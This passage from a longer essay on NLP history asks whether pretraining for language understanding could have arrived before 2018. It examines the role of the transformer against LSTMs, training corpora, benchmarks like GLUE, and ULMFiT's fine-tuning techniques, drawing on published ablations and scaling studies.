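Devlin's defenders can reply that ULMFiT covered only text classification. OpenAI also describes it this way, and presents GPT as extending the approach to reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and other tasks. The arrival of pretraining, as defined earlier, required that breadth, which no small model had shown.

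The reply preserves the argument for GPT and BERT but weakens it for text classification. Devlin's own example is sentiment classification, where ULMFiT gained much more than half a point. If someone had published ULMFiT in 2016, other laboratories would have had the hint that Devlin says was missing. GPT appeared only five months after ULMFiT, so cost does not seem to have held researchers back for long once small models gave good results, although OpenAI may have begun its work earlier. For text classification, at least, the small gains before 2018 had more to do with how researchers trained and fine-tuned their networks than with what they could afford.

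## The case that it needed the transformer

A team at Google published the transformer in mid-2017, and OpenAI announced GPT a year later, about the interval one would expect if pretraining had needed the new architecture. Radford and colleagues make this argument in the GPT paper. They name Dai and Le's paper and ULMFiT as the closest earlier work, and write that using LSTMs "restricts their prediction ability to a short range".

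An LSTM has to keep distant words in its memory, whereas a transformer attends to them directly. On this view, a network that loses distant words learns less about how the parts of a long text fit together, so its pretraining helps less on other tasks.

The transformer also uses hardware better. One of BERT's training batches held 256 sequences of 512 tokens. A transformer layer can multiply all 131,072 tokens by its weights in one operation, while an LSTM layer would need 512 successive operations on only 256 tokens each.

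The transformer has a less obvious advantage in tasks with two texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Devlin and colleagues explain that earlier systems commonly encoded each sentence separately and then used attention to compare them, which took a purpose-built network. A transformer can encode and compare the sentences at once if they are joined into one input, because every token of one can attend to every token of the other. An LSTM can read the joined text too, but it has to compare the second sentence with what its memory retains of the first. Since pretraining for understanding tasks required one model that needed little change from task to task, this may be the best reason to think that its arrival depended on the transformer.

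### GPT with an LSTM

Radford and colleagues tested the architecture by pretraining and fine-tuning an LSTM in the same way as GPT. They also trained GPT's transformer on each task from random weights.

| Task | Pretrained transformer | Pretrained LSTM | Transformer without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 45.4 | 30.3 | 18.9 |
| SST-2: is a film-review sentence favourable? | 91.3 | 90.5 | 84.0 |
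| MRPC: do two news sentences mean the same? | 82.3 | 83.2 | 79.4 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 82.0 | 71.8 | 30.9 |
| QQP: do two questions ask the same thing? | 70.3 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 81.8 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 88.1 | 81.1 | 71.2 |
| RTE: as MNLI, with far less data | 56.0 | 54.6 | 53.8 |
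| Average | 74.7 | 69.1 | 59.9 |

Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points, and leaving out pretraining lowered it by 14.8. These averages suggest that a laboratory that could have had only the transformer or pretraining should have chosen pretraining.

More than half of the pretrained LSTM's lead over the untrained transformer comes from STS-B, though, a task with only 5,700 labelled examples, where the LSTM scored 71.8 and the transformer 30.9. On MNLI, which has 392,000 examples, the untrained transformer beat the pretrained LSTM. A large labelled set does not always reverse the order, since the LSTM stayed ahead on QQP, which is almost as big as MNLI.

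If pretraining needed the transformer, an LSTM should gain less from pretraining than a transformer does. The transformer gained 14.8 points, but the LSTM's gain cannot be calculated because the experiment did not include an LSTM without pretraining.

These results also don't show that the LSTM's weakness was its short range. It fell furthest behind on CoLA, where each input is a single sentence. Radford and colleagues cite GPT's results on two other tasks as evidence that it handles long contexts. GPT beat the best earlier systems by 5.7 points on RACE, a set of school reading-comprehension exams, and by 8.9 points on choosing the right ending for a short story. But the paper does not report the LSTM's scores on either task.

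The two networks also differed in size. The LSTM had one layer of 2,048 units, and the transformer had twelve layers. If the LSTM's word vectors had 768 numbers, like the transformer's, its recurrent layer had about 4 × 2,048 × (768 + 2,048), or 23 million, weights. The transformer's layers had about 85 million. Some of the 5.6 points may therefore come from the difference in size. Radford and colleagues reported no other LSTM, and a deeper or wider one might have done better.

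### ELMo and its successors

ELMo used a much larger LSTM, and its results are the main evidence that the older architecture was good enough. As *Deep contextualized word representations* explains, its forward and backward language models each have two LSTM layers of 4,096 units, and compress each layer's output to 512 numbers. Every word therefore has three vectors: h0, which depends only on its spelling, and h1 and h2, which join the forward and backward outputs of the two layers. The system for a particular task receives a weighted sum of them:

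ELMo vector = γ × (s0 × h0 + s1 × h1 + s2 × h2)

The weights s0, s1 and s2 add up to one, and γ scales the result. The task system learns these four numbers from its labelled examples, while the language models stay frozen. The ELMo team added the vectors to an existing system for each of six tasks.

| Task | System without ELMo | With ELMo | Best earlier single system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: find the answer to a question in a passage | 81.1 | 85.8 | 84.4 |
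| SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 88.0 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Semantic roles: who did what to whom? | 81.4 | 84.6 | 81.7 |
| Coreference: which phrases refer to the same thing? | 67.2 | 70.4 | 67.2 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 90.2 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| SST-5: rate a film-review sentence on five levels | 51.4 | 54.7 | 53.7 |

ELMo's lead on SNLI is smaller than the variation between runs, but on the other tasks, adding ELMo raised the same system's score by two to five points. One pretrained LSTM improved six quite different systems, several of them built for tasks harder than text classification.

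ELMo did not need the best LSTM available. Its team took the design of a language model that Rafal Józefowicz and colleagues had published in 2016 and halved its dimensions to reduce the computation it needed. The original predicted text better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 30.0, compared with ELMo's 39.7. The lack of a suitable architecture therefore cannot explain why nobody extracted features like ELMo's in 2016.

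In August 2018 the same team compared architectures directly in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018). They trained forward and backward language models with LSTMs, a transformer and a convolutional network, and used frozen features from each in the same four task systems.

| Source of the features | Parameters in its contextual layers | Perplexity | MNLI | Semantic roles | Sentence parsing | Names |
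|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | – | – | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 76 million | 39.7 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 151 million | 37.5 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 38 million | 40.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Convolutional, 16 layers | 67 million | 44.5 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

An LSTM did best on all four tasks, but by such small margins that the architecture hardly seems to matter. The transformer had half the parameters of the smaller LSTM, so this comparison put it at a disadvantage, whereas GPT's had favoured it. The transformer also ran three to five times as fast, although Peters and colleagues note that their LSTM code was less well optimised.

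The training text put the transformer at a further disadvantage. All these models learned from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a news collection whose compilers had shuffled the sentences. A network trained on it cannot benefit from connecting distant sentences. Radford and colleagues chose books for GPT partly for this reason.

The MNLI column helps explain why the LSTM in GPT's ablation did poorly. That LSTM was pretrained and scored 73.7. The system that Peters and colleagues used scored 77.0 with word vectors alone and 80.1 with features from the four-layer LSTM, only two points below GPT. Their system was also built from LSTMs, but it read each sentence in both directions and compared the two sentences with attention. The LSTM in GPT's ablation did neither, and this probably caused much of its deficit on MNLI, rather than an inability of LSTMs to learn from plain text. However, their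 system was designed specifically for pairs of sentences, and GPT did without such a design.

### Predicting hidden words

BERT gave the transformer a training task that suited it particularly well. A model that predicts the next word has to process each word without using the words after it. In "open a bank account", it has to process "bank" without "account", the word that settles its meaning. This restriction makes sense for a program that writes text, but a program that classifies finished text doesn't need it.

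Letting the network attend to words in both directions does not work if it has more than one layer. Suppose it must predict "bank" from the words around it, including "a". In the first layer, the position of "a" attends to "bank" and takes up information about it. In the second layer, the position making the prediction attends to "a" and gets that information, so the network could score perfectly by copying the word.

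Devlin and colleagues avoided this by hiding the words to be predicted. In one of Devlin's examples, a man goes to the ___ and buys a ___ of milk, and the network has to supply "store" and "gallon". The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The exceptions are meant to reduce the difference between pretraining and fine-tuning, since the marker never occurs in a real task. Hiding fewer words would mean training takes more computation, because the network learns only from the words it predicts, and hiding more would leave it too little context.

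A transformer can easily be changed to use the context on both sides of a word. Removing the restriction that stops each position from attending to later ones lets every layer combine the two sides. An LSTM reads in only one direction, so covering both sides takes two of them. In 2016, Oren Melamud and colleagues built a system in which one LSTM read up to a missing word from the left and another from the right, but it combined the two sides only after both LSTMs had finished. A stack of two-way LSTM layers could in principle learn from hidden words as BERT does, since the hidden words are absent from its input too, but it would still have to process each text token by token.

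Devlin and colleagues measured the value of masked training by comparing a masked version of the smaller BERT with a left-to-right version that was pretrained on the same text and otherwise the same. The left-to-right model's accuracy was 82.1% on MNLI, down from 83.9% with masking, and 77.5% on MRPC, down from 86.5%. Its SQuAD score was 77.8, down from 87.9. The SQuAD drop is not surprising, because a system needs to know what follows each word to mark an answer in a passage. Adding a two-way LSTM on top of the left-to-right transformer raised the SQuAD score to 84.9 but lowered MRPC accuracy further, to 75.7%.

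These tests held the architecture fixed, but the published systems of 2018 differed in several ways at once. ULMFiT, for instance, had 33 million parameters and learned from 103 million words, while GPT had 117 million parameters and a corpus nearly ten times as large. In *On the comparability of pre-trained language models*, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020) argue that comparing such systems cannot fully separate the effects of architecture, text and computation.

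In *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP* (2023), Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues removed most of these differences by pretraining the models again. They gave every model the smaller BERT's transformer and BERT's training text, fine-tuned all the weights, and spent similar effort on tuning each one. Their version of ELMo was a forward and a backward transformer, which they fine-tuned together, averaging their label probabilities. It scored 76.8 on GLUE, compared with 78.0 for BERT and 75.4 for a left-to-right model like GPT.

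The GPT-like model's average may be slightly too high. It includes an MNLI score of 87.4, which is above even the larger BERT's 86.7 and well above the scores of the ensembles that Nityasya and colleagues built from models of this kind. If 87.4 is a misprint for 82.4, the average should be 74.8. The ELMo-style model had the advantage of two complete networks.

Even so, the training objective accounts for only a small part of BERT's lead over the original ELMo system, which scored 70.3 on the same measure. The advantage of masked training also depended on long pretraining. After 200,000 steps instead of a million, BERT led the left-to-right model by only half a point, 74.8 to 74.3, and averaging a forward and a backward model gave a higher score than either, 75.9. Nityasya and colleagues suggest that BERT learns more slowly because it predicts only 15% of the tokens in each batch.

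Their experiment does not show that an LSTM would have done as well, because they never trained one. Their ELMo-style model scored 6.5 points higher than the original ELMo, but it used a transformer, full fine-tuning and more text. They attribute the improvement to all three, so replacing the LSTM with a transformer could account for anywhere from a little to most of it.

### How the gap grows with scale

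Larger experiments on word prediction support Radford and colleagues' claim about range. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, trained on the same web text in stretches of 1,024 tokens. When the models had equal numbers of parameters, not counting word vectors, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but later tokens less well.

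Most GLUE inputs are one or two sentences long, which is within the range where Kaplan and colleagues found little difference between LSTMs and transformers. An LSTM's short range should therefore have mattered more for reading comprehension than for most of GLUE. The short range could still have reduced what the LSTM learned during pretraining, but their experiment included no fine-tuning, so it did not test whether this would affect GLUE results.

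Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked how much more computation an LSTM needs to predict text as well as a transformer. They fitted a curve to each architecture's results, with L for the part of the prediction error that training can remove and C for the computation used:

LSTM: L = k1 × C^(−a)

Transformer: L = k2 × C^(−b)

The exponents a and b give the rate at which error falls as computation rises. If b equals a, the LSTM always needs the same multiple of the transformer's computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that b is larger, so the multiple grows as the target becomes harder:

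C(LSTM) ÷ C(transformer) ∝ L^(−(1/a − 1/b))

To reach an error of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the multiple at about 77 for the training budgets of 2017 and 352 for those of 2023. If the factor of 77 applied to GPT, an equally good LSTM would have taken more than six years to train on OpenAI's eight-processor machine, instead of a month. That estimate does not include the extra time an LSTM takes because it reads tokens in sequence.

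The true factor could be much smaller. The largest LSTM in the study had 20.5 million parameters, and the estimates for bigger budgets are extrapolated from the curves. The transformer in the main comparison had several improvements from after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that thorough tuning might narrow the gap. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated the transformer's advantage at between 3 and 46 times.

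Their results do lend some support to the design of GPT's ablation. They used single-layer LSTMs because these did better than two-layer ones at both the smallest and largest sizes they tried, so Radford and colleagues' choice of one layer may have weakened the LSTM less than it seems. But Peters and colleagues, using far bigger networks, got lower perplexity from four layers than from two.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

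More recent work separates two properties that the transformer combined: attention, and the ability to process all positions at once. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining Without Attention*, replaced BERT's attention with a state-space model, a kind of recurrent layer that updates its memory x with each new input u by fixed multiplications:

x_k = A × x_(k−1) + B × u_k

y_k = C × x_k

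Because A, B and C do not change from token to token, the output can be written directly in terms of the inputs:

y_k = CB × u_k + CAB × u_(k−1) + CA²B × u_(k−2) + …

A processor can compute this sum for every position at the same time, but an LSTM has to process tokens in order because its gates at each token depend on its output at the previous one.

Wang, Yan and colleagues pretrained networks about the size of the larger BERT on 11 billion tokens. Replacing attention with state-space layers alone lowered the GLUE average from 83.3 to 77.2. Adding gates that multiply the forward and backward outputs together brought it back to 83.3, level with BERT. After 29 billion tokens, both models scored 84.8. In *Hydra*, Hwang, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) reported 84.3 for a different two-way state-space model, 0.8 points more than BERT.

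So a network can reach BERT's level on GLUE without attention. These designs came too late to be an option in 2018, but they suggest that parallel training was the more important of the transformer's two advantages for this kind of task. Wang, Yan and colleagues also found that their networks with and without gates predicted hidden words about equally well, despite the six-point difference on GLUE. Gundlach and colleagues' multiples measure only word prediction, so they may not carry over to understanding tasks.

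The old LSTM scored close to the transformer in one study with little training text. Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024), in *BabyHGRN*, trained five architectures with 300 to 360 million parameters on ten million words and tested them, without fine-tuning, on grammar and basic knowledge of the world. The LSTM averaged 54.8 and the transformer 56.0, while three modern recurrent designs scored between 56.7 and 57.5. Guessing would score about 50 on most of these tests, so none of the networks had learned much. Haller and colleagues then fine-tuned a larger version of the best recurrent design on tasks from GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE. It averaged 63.0, while a transformer from the competition they had entered averaged 63.3. The recurrent design moved ahead, to 65.8, only after a second round of training on the first model's predictions.

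### The arrival and what came after it

If OpenAI had built GPT with the LSTM from its ablation, the result would not have counted as the arrival of pretraining for understanding tasks. The LSTM beat the best earlier system on only one of the eight GLUE tasks in the table, QQP, while the transformer did so on five. The LSTM's average of 69.1 was also about five points below the specialist systems' combined average of 74.0. The transformer led those systems by so little that a better LSTM would have had to recover most of the 5.6 points between the LSTM and the transformer to match them.

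It might have recovered some of them. An LSTM of ELMo's size was available, and Nityasya and colleagues' results suggest that combining a forward and a backward model adds a point or two. Researchers had already used attention between two sentences on top of LSTMs for SNLI in 2015. Adding a single such attention layer, the same for every task with two texts, would have been a small enough change to satisfy the definition. But none of the experiments described here combined these components and fine-tuned the whole network on GLUE. Such a system could plausibly have matched the specialist systems on several tasks, but it seems less likely to have beaten them overall.

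The transformer was therefore probably necessary for the June 2018 arrival, when the margin was thin and nobody had a stronger LSTM ready. Pretraining was useful even without it, since ELMo improved six kinds of system and ULMFiT improved text classification. A laboratory with the transformer in 2015 would have had a good chance of building something like GPT early, if it was willing to pretrain a large network before anyone had shown that this would work.

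The case is stronger for the models that came after GPT. BERT's larger version had three times as many parameters as GPT and trained on more than three times as much text, and its successors grew much further. Even if the LSTM's disadvantage was several times smaller than Gundlach and colleagues estimate, it would have made LSTM versions of those models too expensive to train. Recurrent networks did not match BERT on GLUE until four years later.

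## The case that corpora and benchmarks were missing

A laboratory that had the transformer in 2015 would also have needed plain text for pretraining and labelled tests to show that pretraining had helped. Text was plentiful by then, but it is harder to say whether suitable tests existed.

### Text available by 2015

Three of the four systems of 2018 learned from text that researchers already had in 2015. The fourth, ULMFiT, used a later selection of Wikipedia articles.

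| Corpus | Available from | Words | Form | 2018 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 2001 | 2.5 billion in BERT's copy | whole articles | BERT |
| Common Crawl | 2008 | many billions | web pages | none |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | December 2013 | 0.83 billion | shuffled news sentences | ELMo |
| BookCorpus | June 2015 | 0.8 to 1 billion | whole books | GPT, BERT |
| WikiText-103 | September 2016 | 0.1 billion | whole Wikipedia articles | ULMFiT |

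BookCorpus was a by-product of *Aligning Books and Movies* (2015), in which Zhu, Kiros and colleagues wanted to match film scenes to passages in novels. They trained a sentence network on the books, without labels, to help with the matching. Devlin and colleagues count 800 million words in the collection, fewer than the 985 million reported in the Skip-Thought paper.

The 2016 paper *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* introduced WikiText-103 to replace the Penn Treebank, a small newspaper collection that gave language models little training in using words from much earlier in a text. Any laboratory could have assembled a similar set of Wikipedia articles sooner, since the articles were public and ULMFiT needed only about a twenty-fifth as many words as BERT took from Wikipedia. The GloVe word vectors of 2014 had already been trained on 42 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of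 web pages.

### The trouble with shuffled sentences

In 2015, the One Billion Word Benchmark was the obvious corpus for training a large language model. Radford and colleagues did not use it for GPT because they thought shuffling its sentences had destroyed long-range structure. Devlin and colleagues also say that using whole documents is critical.

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, built their corpus from news text on a machine translation workshop's website. Removing duplicate sentences cut it from 2.9 billion words to 0.83 billion. They shuffled the sentences, which were already in random order in the source, and warned that the benchmark was therefore "not useful" for studying context across sentences. This mattered little because they wanted to compare ways of predicting words for uses such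 as speech recognition, and their standard baseline looked only at the previous four words.

In a novel, "She put it back on the shelf" follows sentences that establish who "she" is and what "it" is. A model that uses this information predicts the next words better, so training strengthens its ability to keep track of earlier sentences. In a shuffled corpus, the preceding sentence comes from an unrelated article, so retaining it doesn't improve the model's predictions.

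Neither the GPT paper nor the BERT paper measured how much pretraining on isolated sentences hurt performance. The largest estimate comes from *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019), which compared a transformer pretrained on single news sentences, averaging 23 words, with one pretrained on web paragraphs, averaging 50. With 4.5 billion tokens each, the news model averaged 77.3 on GLUE's development sets and the web model 80.8. The web model led by 11.5 points on RTE, which requires relating two sentences, but the news model was slightly ahead on the film-review task, where each input is a single sentence. With an eighth as much text, 562 million tokens, the web model still averaged 79.9, higher than the news model trained on the full 4.5 billion.

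News and web pages also differ in subject and style, so sentence length may not explain the whole gap. But the news model did worse even on MRPC, whose sentences come from news stories.

*RoBERTa* (2019), which retrained BERT with an improved procedure, offers a cleaner comparison because the models it compared were trained on the same books and Wikipedia articles. Replacing pairs of long passages with pairs of single sentences lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.1 points and the score on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension test, by 1.7. This change was milder than full shuffling because some of the pairs still came from the same passage.

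The order of sentences may matter less than keeping related ones together. When Lee, Hudson and colleagues (2020) shuffled the sentences within each pretraining input in *SLM*, the SQuAD score rose from 89.8 to 90.1. A paragraph may be enough context for GLUE, since very long stretches of text didn't help in the cloze experiments. Cutting the books and Wikipedia into blocks of 512 tokens gave a GLUE average of 78.9, compared with 79.7 for the original sentences and paragraphs.

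GPT led the combined specialist systems by little more than a point, so losing even half the 3.5 points in the news comparison could have erased that lead. A team that chose the standard corpus in 2015 might therefore have missed pretraining's success because of that choice. But other corpora were available, since BookCorpus came out that June and Wikipedia already existed. Shuffled text was also still useful for pretraining, as ELMo learned from it and improved six systems.

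### How much text pretraining needs

The usable corpora of 2015 held one to three billion words, and later models learned from much more. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tested how much difference this makes by comparing RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, with similar models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words.

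Models needed surprisingly little text to learn grammar. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. With 100 million words, the models came within nine points of human accuracy, and all the remaining text added only six points. Zhang and colleagues also froze the networks and trained small classifiers to read grammatical and semantic features from their outputs. They estimated that fewer than 20 million words gave 90% of the possible improvement.

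However, when models were fine-tuned on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, scores on most of the tasks rose fastest after the first billion words of pretraining text, and they were generally still rising at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these tasks depend on common sense, which a model needs much more text to learn than it needs for grammar.

GPT learned from BookCorpus alone, although the corpus looks too small on this evidence. GPT went through the books 100 times, and BERT went through its text about 40 times, so both networks processed tens of billions of words from far smaller corpora.

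Repetition may also explain a result that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as contrary to theirs. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced Google's T5 model and tested pretraining on cut-down corpora. Zhang and colleagues report that T5 performed similarly with about 500 million words and with 34 billion. Every T5 run processed the same total amount of text, repeating the corpus where necessary, whereas Zhang's models stopped training early. T5's scores did fall as the corpus shrank and was repeated more, but the T5 paper concludes that some repetition may do no harm.

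Other experiments with fixed training lengths also found small gains from more text. In the cloze study, increasing the web text from 562 million to 18 billion tokens, a factor of 32, raised the GLUE average from 79.9 to 81.3. In the RoBERTa study, an improved training recipe raised MNLI accuracy 2.4 points above BERT's, to 89.0%, with roughly the same books and articles. Ten times as much text then raised it to 89.3%, and training five times as long on the larger corpus raised it to 90.2%.

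A yearly competition called BabyLM looks for the lower limit. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division, about what a child might hear. In the 2025 round they could also go through the text no more than ten times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, give these average scores on language tasks:

| Model | 100 million words | 10 million words |
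|---|---|---|
| Best entrant on language tasks | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| Best version of the previous year's winning design | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| Standard GPT-2 design | 55.4 | 49.1 |

The previous year's winning design scored 5.7 points lower when trained on a tenth of the text. Some of the models trained on 100 million words matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, but scored below both that model and people on the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks.

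The organisers introduced the ten-pass limit because extra passes had improved scores in 2024. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between computation and performance, even with so little text. The correlation was much weaker in 2025, with the limit in place.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) kept both word limits for the fourth round. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a model that follows that round's rules and learns how to split words. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 78.2% on BLiMP but only 55.4% on a test of world knowledge where guessing scores 50%. Even after a decade of better methods, a model trained on 100 million words still learns much more about grammar than about the world.

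More text therefore would not have made pretraining arrive earlier. GPT's training corpus was available three years before GPT, and a bigger one would have brought a modest gain. To get more out of a billion words, a laboratory needed the computation to go through them many times.

### Labelled tests, old and new

The argument about benchmarks is that a good general method could earn researchers little credit. A new system attracts attention by setting a record on a task, where it competes against systems built for that task. A general method that comes a close second on ten tasks sets no records, although its average may be the best. Until GLUE appeared in April 2018, no widely used benchmark ranked systems by their average across tasks.

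The older tests may also have been too easy. Dai and Le worked mainly on sentiment and topic classification, where counting words already gave good results and left less room for improvement from a network that understood sentences. The large collections of harder questions came later, with SNLI in 2015, SQuAD in 2016 and MultiNLI (MNLI) in 2018.

GPT's results seem to support the argument. The table lists its twelve data sets by age. The third column gives the points GPT gained from pretraining, where Radford and colleagues measured this, and the last column compares GPT with the best earlier system.

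| Data set | Published | Gain from pretraining | GPT against the earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 2005 | +2.9 | −3.7 |
| RTE | 2005–2009 | +2.2 | −5.7 |
| SST-2 | 2013 | +7.3 | −1.9 |
| SNLI | 2015 | – | +0.6 |
| Story Cloze: choose a story's ending | 2016 | – | +8.9 |
| RACE: school reading exams | 2017 | – | +5.7 |
| STS-B | 2017 | +51.1 | +1.0 |
| QQP | 2017 | +4.8 | +4.2 |
| SciTail: does a sentence support a science answer? | 2018 | – | +5.0 |
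| MNLI | 2018 | +6.1 | +1.5 |
| QNLI | 2018 | +16.9 | +5.8 |
| CoLA | 2018 | +26.5 | +10.4 |

GPT set records on all eight data sets published after 2015 but on only one of the four older ones, where it beat the previous record by 0.6 points. Among the tasks in the third column, pretraining added an average of about four points to the three older ones and 21 to the five newer ones, or nearly 14 without the extreme result on STS-B. If only the older tests had existed, GPT would not have met the definition of the arrival.

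### Could a 2015 test have shown the gain?

That comparison is unfair to the older tests because it uses the best scores from 2018. A GPT-like model in late 2015 would have had weaker models to beat. On SNLI, an attention network scored two points above Skip-Thought's 81.5% that November, so GPT's 89.9% would have beaten the network by about six points. By 2018 a single specialist model had reached 88.5% and a combination of five had reached 89.3%, which left little room for improvement. SNLI also became less informative as researchers studied it. Ruder cites a finding that a program could classify about 67% of the examples from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the examples left clues, such as negations in contradictory sentences.

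The SST-2 record was also recent. A 2017 OpenAI system, itself a pretrained LSTM, had set it, so GPT's 91.3% would probably have been a record two years earlier. On MRPC, GPT would have missed the record in any year since 2013, when the best result was set.

RTE came from a series of public competitions in textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT scored 56.0% on it, not far above guessing. But both sizes of BERT, pretrained only on books and Wikipedia, beat the best neural system before GPT, and the larger one reached 70.1%. That score might have impressed a 2015 audience less, since some hand-built competition entries had reported 75% or more on the test sets of individual years.

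The Winograd schemas, which date from 2011, test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." They require common sense, and word counts barely help, so they seem well suited to showing the benefits of pretraining, though in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, scores on a task of this kind rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text. An ensemble of RoBERTa models got 89.0% of GLUE's version right in 2019, after RoBERTa's developers abandoned the task's troublesome format and pretrained on ten times as much text as BERT used.

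In June 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le used LSTM language models rather than transformers to beat earlier systems on Winograd schemas, partly by training on story-like web pages picked from Common Crawl. Without fine-tuning the models, they replaced the pronoun with each possible noun and chose the sentence to which the model gave the higher probability. Radford and colleagues tried a similar method with GPT and saw its answers improve steadily during pretraining. OpenAI also reported a new best result for GPT on COPA, a 2011 test of choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event.

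ELMo is better evidence because its results did not depend on new benchmarks. Of the six data sets it was tested on, only SQuAD was published after 2015, and the data set for recognising names dates from 2003. ELMo improved results on name recognition, semantic role labelling, coreference and five-level sentiment classification, all of which a laboratory could have tried in 2015.

ELMo was also credited with being general without a single score to show it. Its paper appeared before GLUE, reported six separate results, and won the best paper award at NAACL, a leading NLP conference. Even Skip-Thought, which set hardly any records on its eight tasks, was accepted at NIPS in 2015. Reviewers could evidently tell from separate results that one method had done well across tasks.

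The GLUE benchmark came too late to have prompted ELMo or ULMFiT. It appeared only two months before GPT, which also used four data sets from outside GLUE. GLUE did make later progress easier to follow. By July 2019, an ensemble of RoBERTa models had reached 88.5 on its public leaderboard, where GPT had scored 72.8 thirteen months earlier.

The lack of a common benchmark therefore did not by itself prevent pretraining from arriving earlier. A model as good as BERT would have stood out on almost any test available in 2015. A small or briefly trained general model, the kind a laboratory would build first, would have stood out less. Such a model learns grammar early and common sense late, but entailment and Winograd schemas depended heavily on common sense, and sentiment could often be judged from single words. A grammar test like CoLA might have shown some early promise, but CoLA did not exist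 until 2018. The lack of such tests may have contributed to the delay by hiding the first small gains that could have justified paying for a larger training run.

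## The case that nobody knew how to fine-tune

Early gains from pretraining may have been small partly because researchers fine-tuned their networks badly. Howard and Ruder argued this in their ULMFiT paper, published in January 2018. They thought fine-tuning language models was a sound idea, and wrote that adoption had suffered from "our lack of knowledge of how to train them effectively".

A fine-tuned network can overfit, memorising the labelled examples instead of learning something that works on new texts. It can also lose what it learned in pretraining. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in networks trained on one task and then another. Both tasks use the same weights, and the later training does nothing to preserve the earlier skill. Another risk in fine-tuning is that the new output layer starts from random weights,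 so the first corrections it passes down to the pretrained layers are mostly noise.

Howard and Ruder overstate how badly earlier attempts had gone. They write that Dai and Le needed millions of documents from the task's own field, but Dai and Le used that many only for the small Rotten Tomatoes dataset, not for IMDB. Howard and Ruder also cite a 2016 study in which Lili Mou and colleagues found that fine-tuning failed between unrelated tasks. But Mou and colleagues only transferred networks from one labelled classification task to another, as Peters, Ruder and Smith point out in *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (2019). Their result was not evidence against pretraining on plain text, though it may have discouraged people from trying it.

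### ULMFiT's method

ULMFiT starts from the AWD-LSTM, a language model that Stephen Merity and colleagues published in 2017. It is an ordinary LSTM with three layers of 1,150 units and carefully tuned dropout in several parts of the network. Howard and Ruder train it in three stages:

1. The network learns to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, or 103 million words.
2. It continues to predict words, but in the task's own text, such as film reviews. This stage needs no labels, so unlabelled reviews help too.
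3. Two new layers replace the word-prediction output, and the network learns to classify.

Dai and Le's classifier received only the LSTM's state after the last word. ULMFiT's classifier also receives the average and maximum of the LSTM's outputs across the text, so an opinion in the opening sentence can affect the classification directly.

The last two stages control the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Howard and Ruder give every layer its own rate. If θ(l) stands for the weights of layer l and η(l) for its learning rate, each step makes this change:

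θ(l) ← θ(l) − η(l) × (gradient of the error with respect to θ(l))

η(l−1) = η(l) ÷ 2.6

If the top layer has a learning rate of 0.01, the next two have rates of about 0.0038 and 0.0015. The reasoning comes from image recognition, where lower layers hold general knowledge worth preserving and upper layers hold knowledge specific to the old task.

The rates also change during training, following what Howard and Ruder call a slanted triangular schedule. For a run of T steps, the rate at step t is:

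cut = 0.1 × T

p = t ÷ cut, while t is less than cut

p = 1 − (t − cut) ÷ (9 × cut), afterwards

η(t) = η(max) × (1 + 31 × p) ÷ 32

In a run of 1,000 steps, the learning rate climbs from 0.0003 to 0.01 over the first 100 steps, then falls in a straight line back to 0.0003. Training moves the weights quickly to a promising region, then refines them there for the rest of the run.

The third stage adds gradual unfreezing. Only the top layer trains during the first pass through the labelled examples, and each later pass adds the next layer down until the whole network is training. The output layer is therefore no longer random when the lower layers start training.

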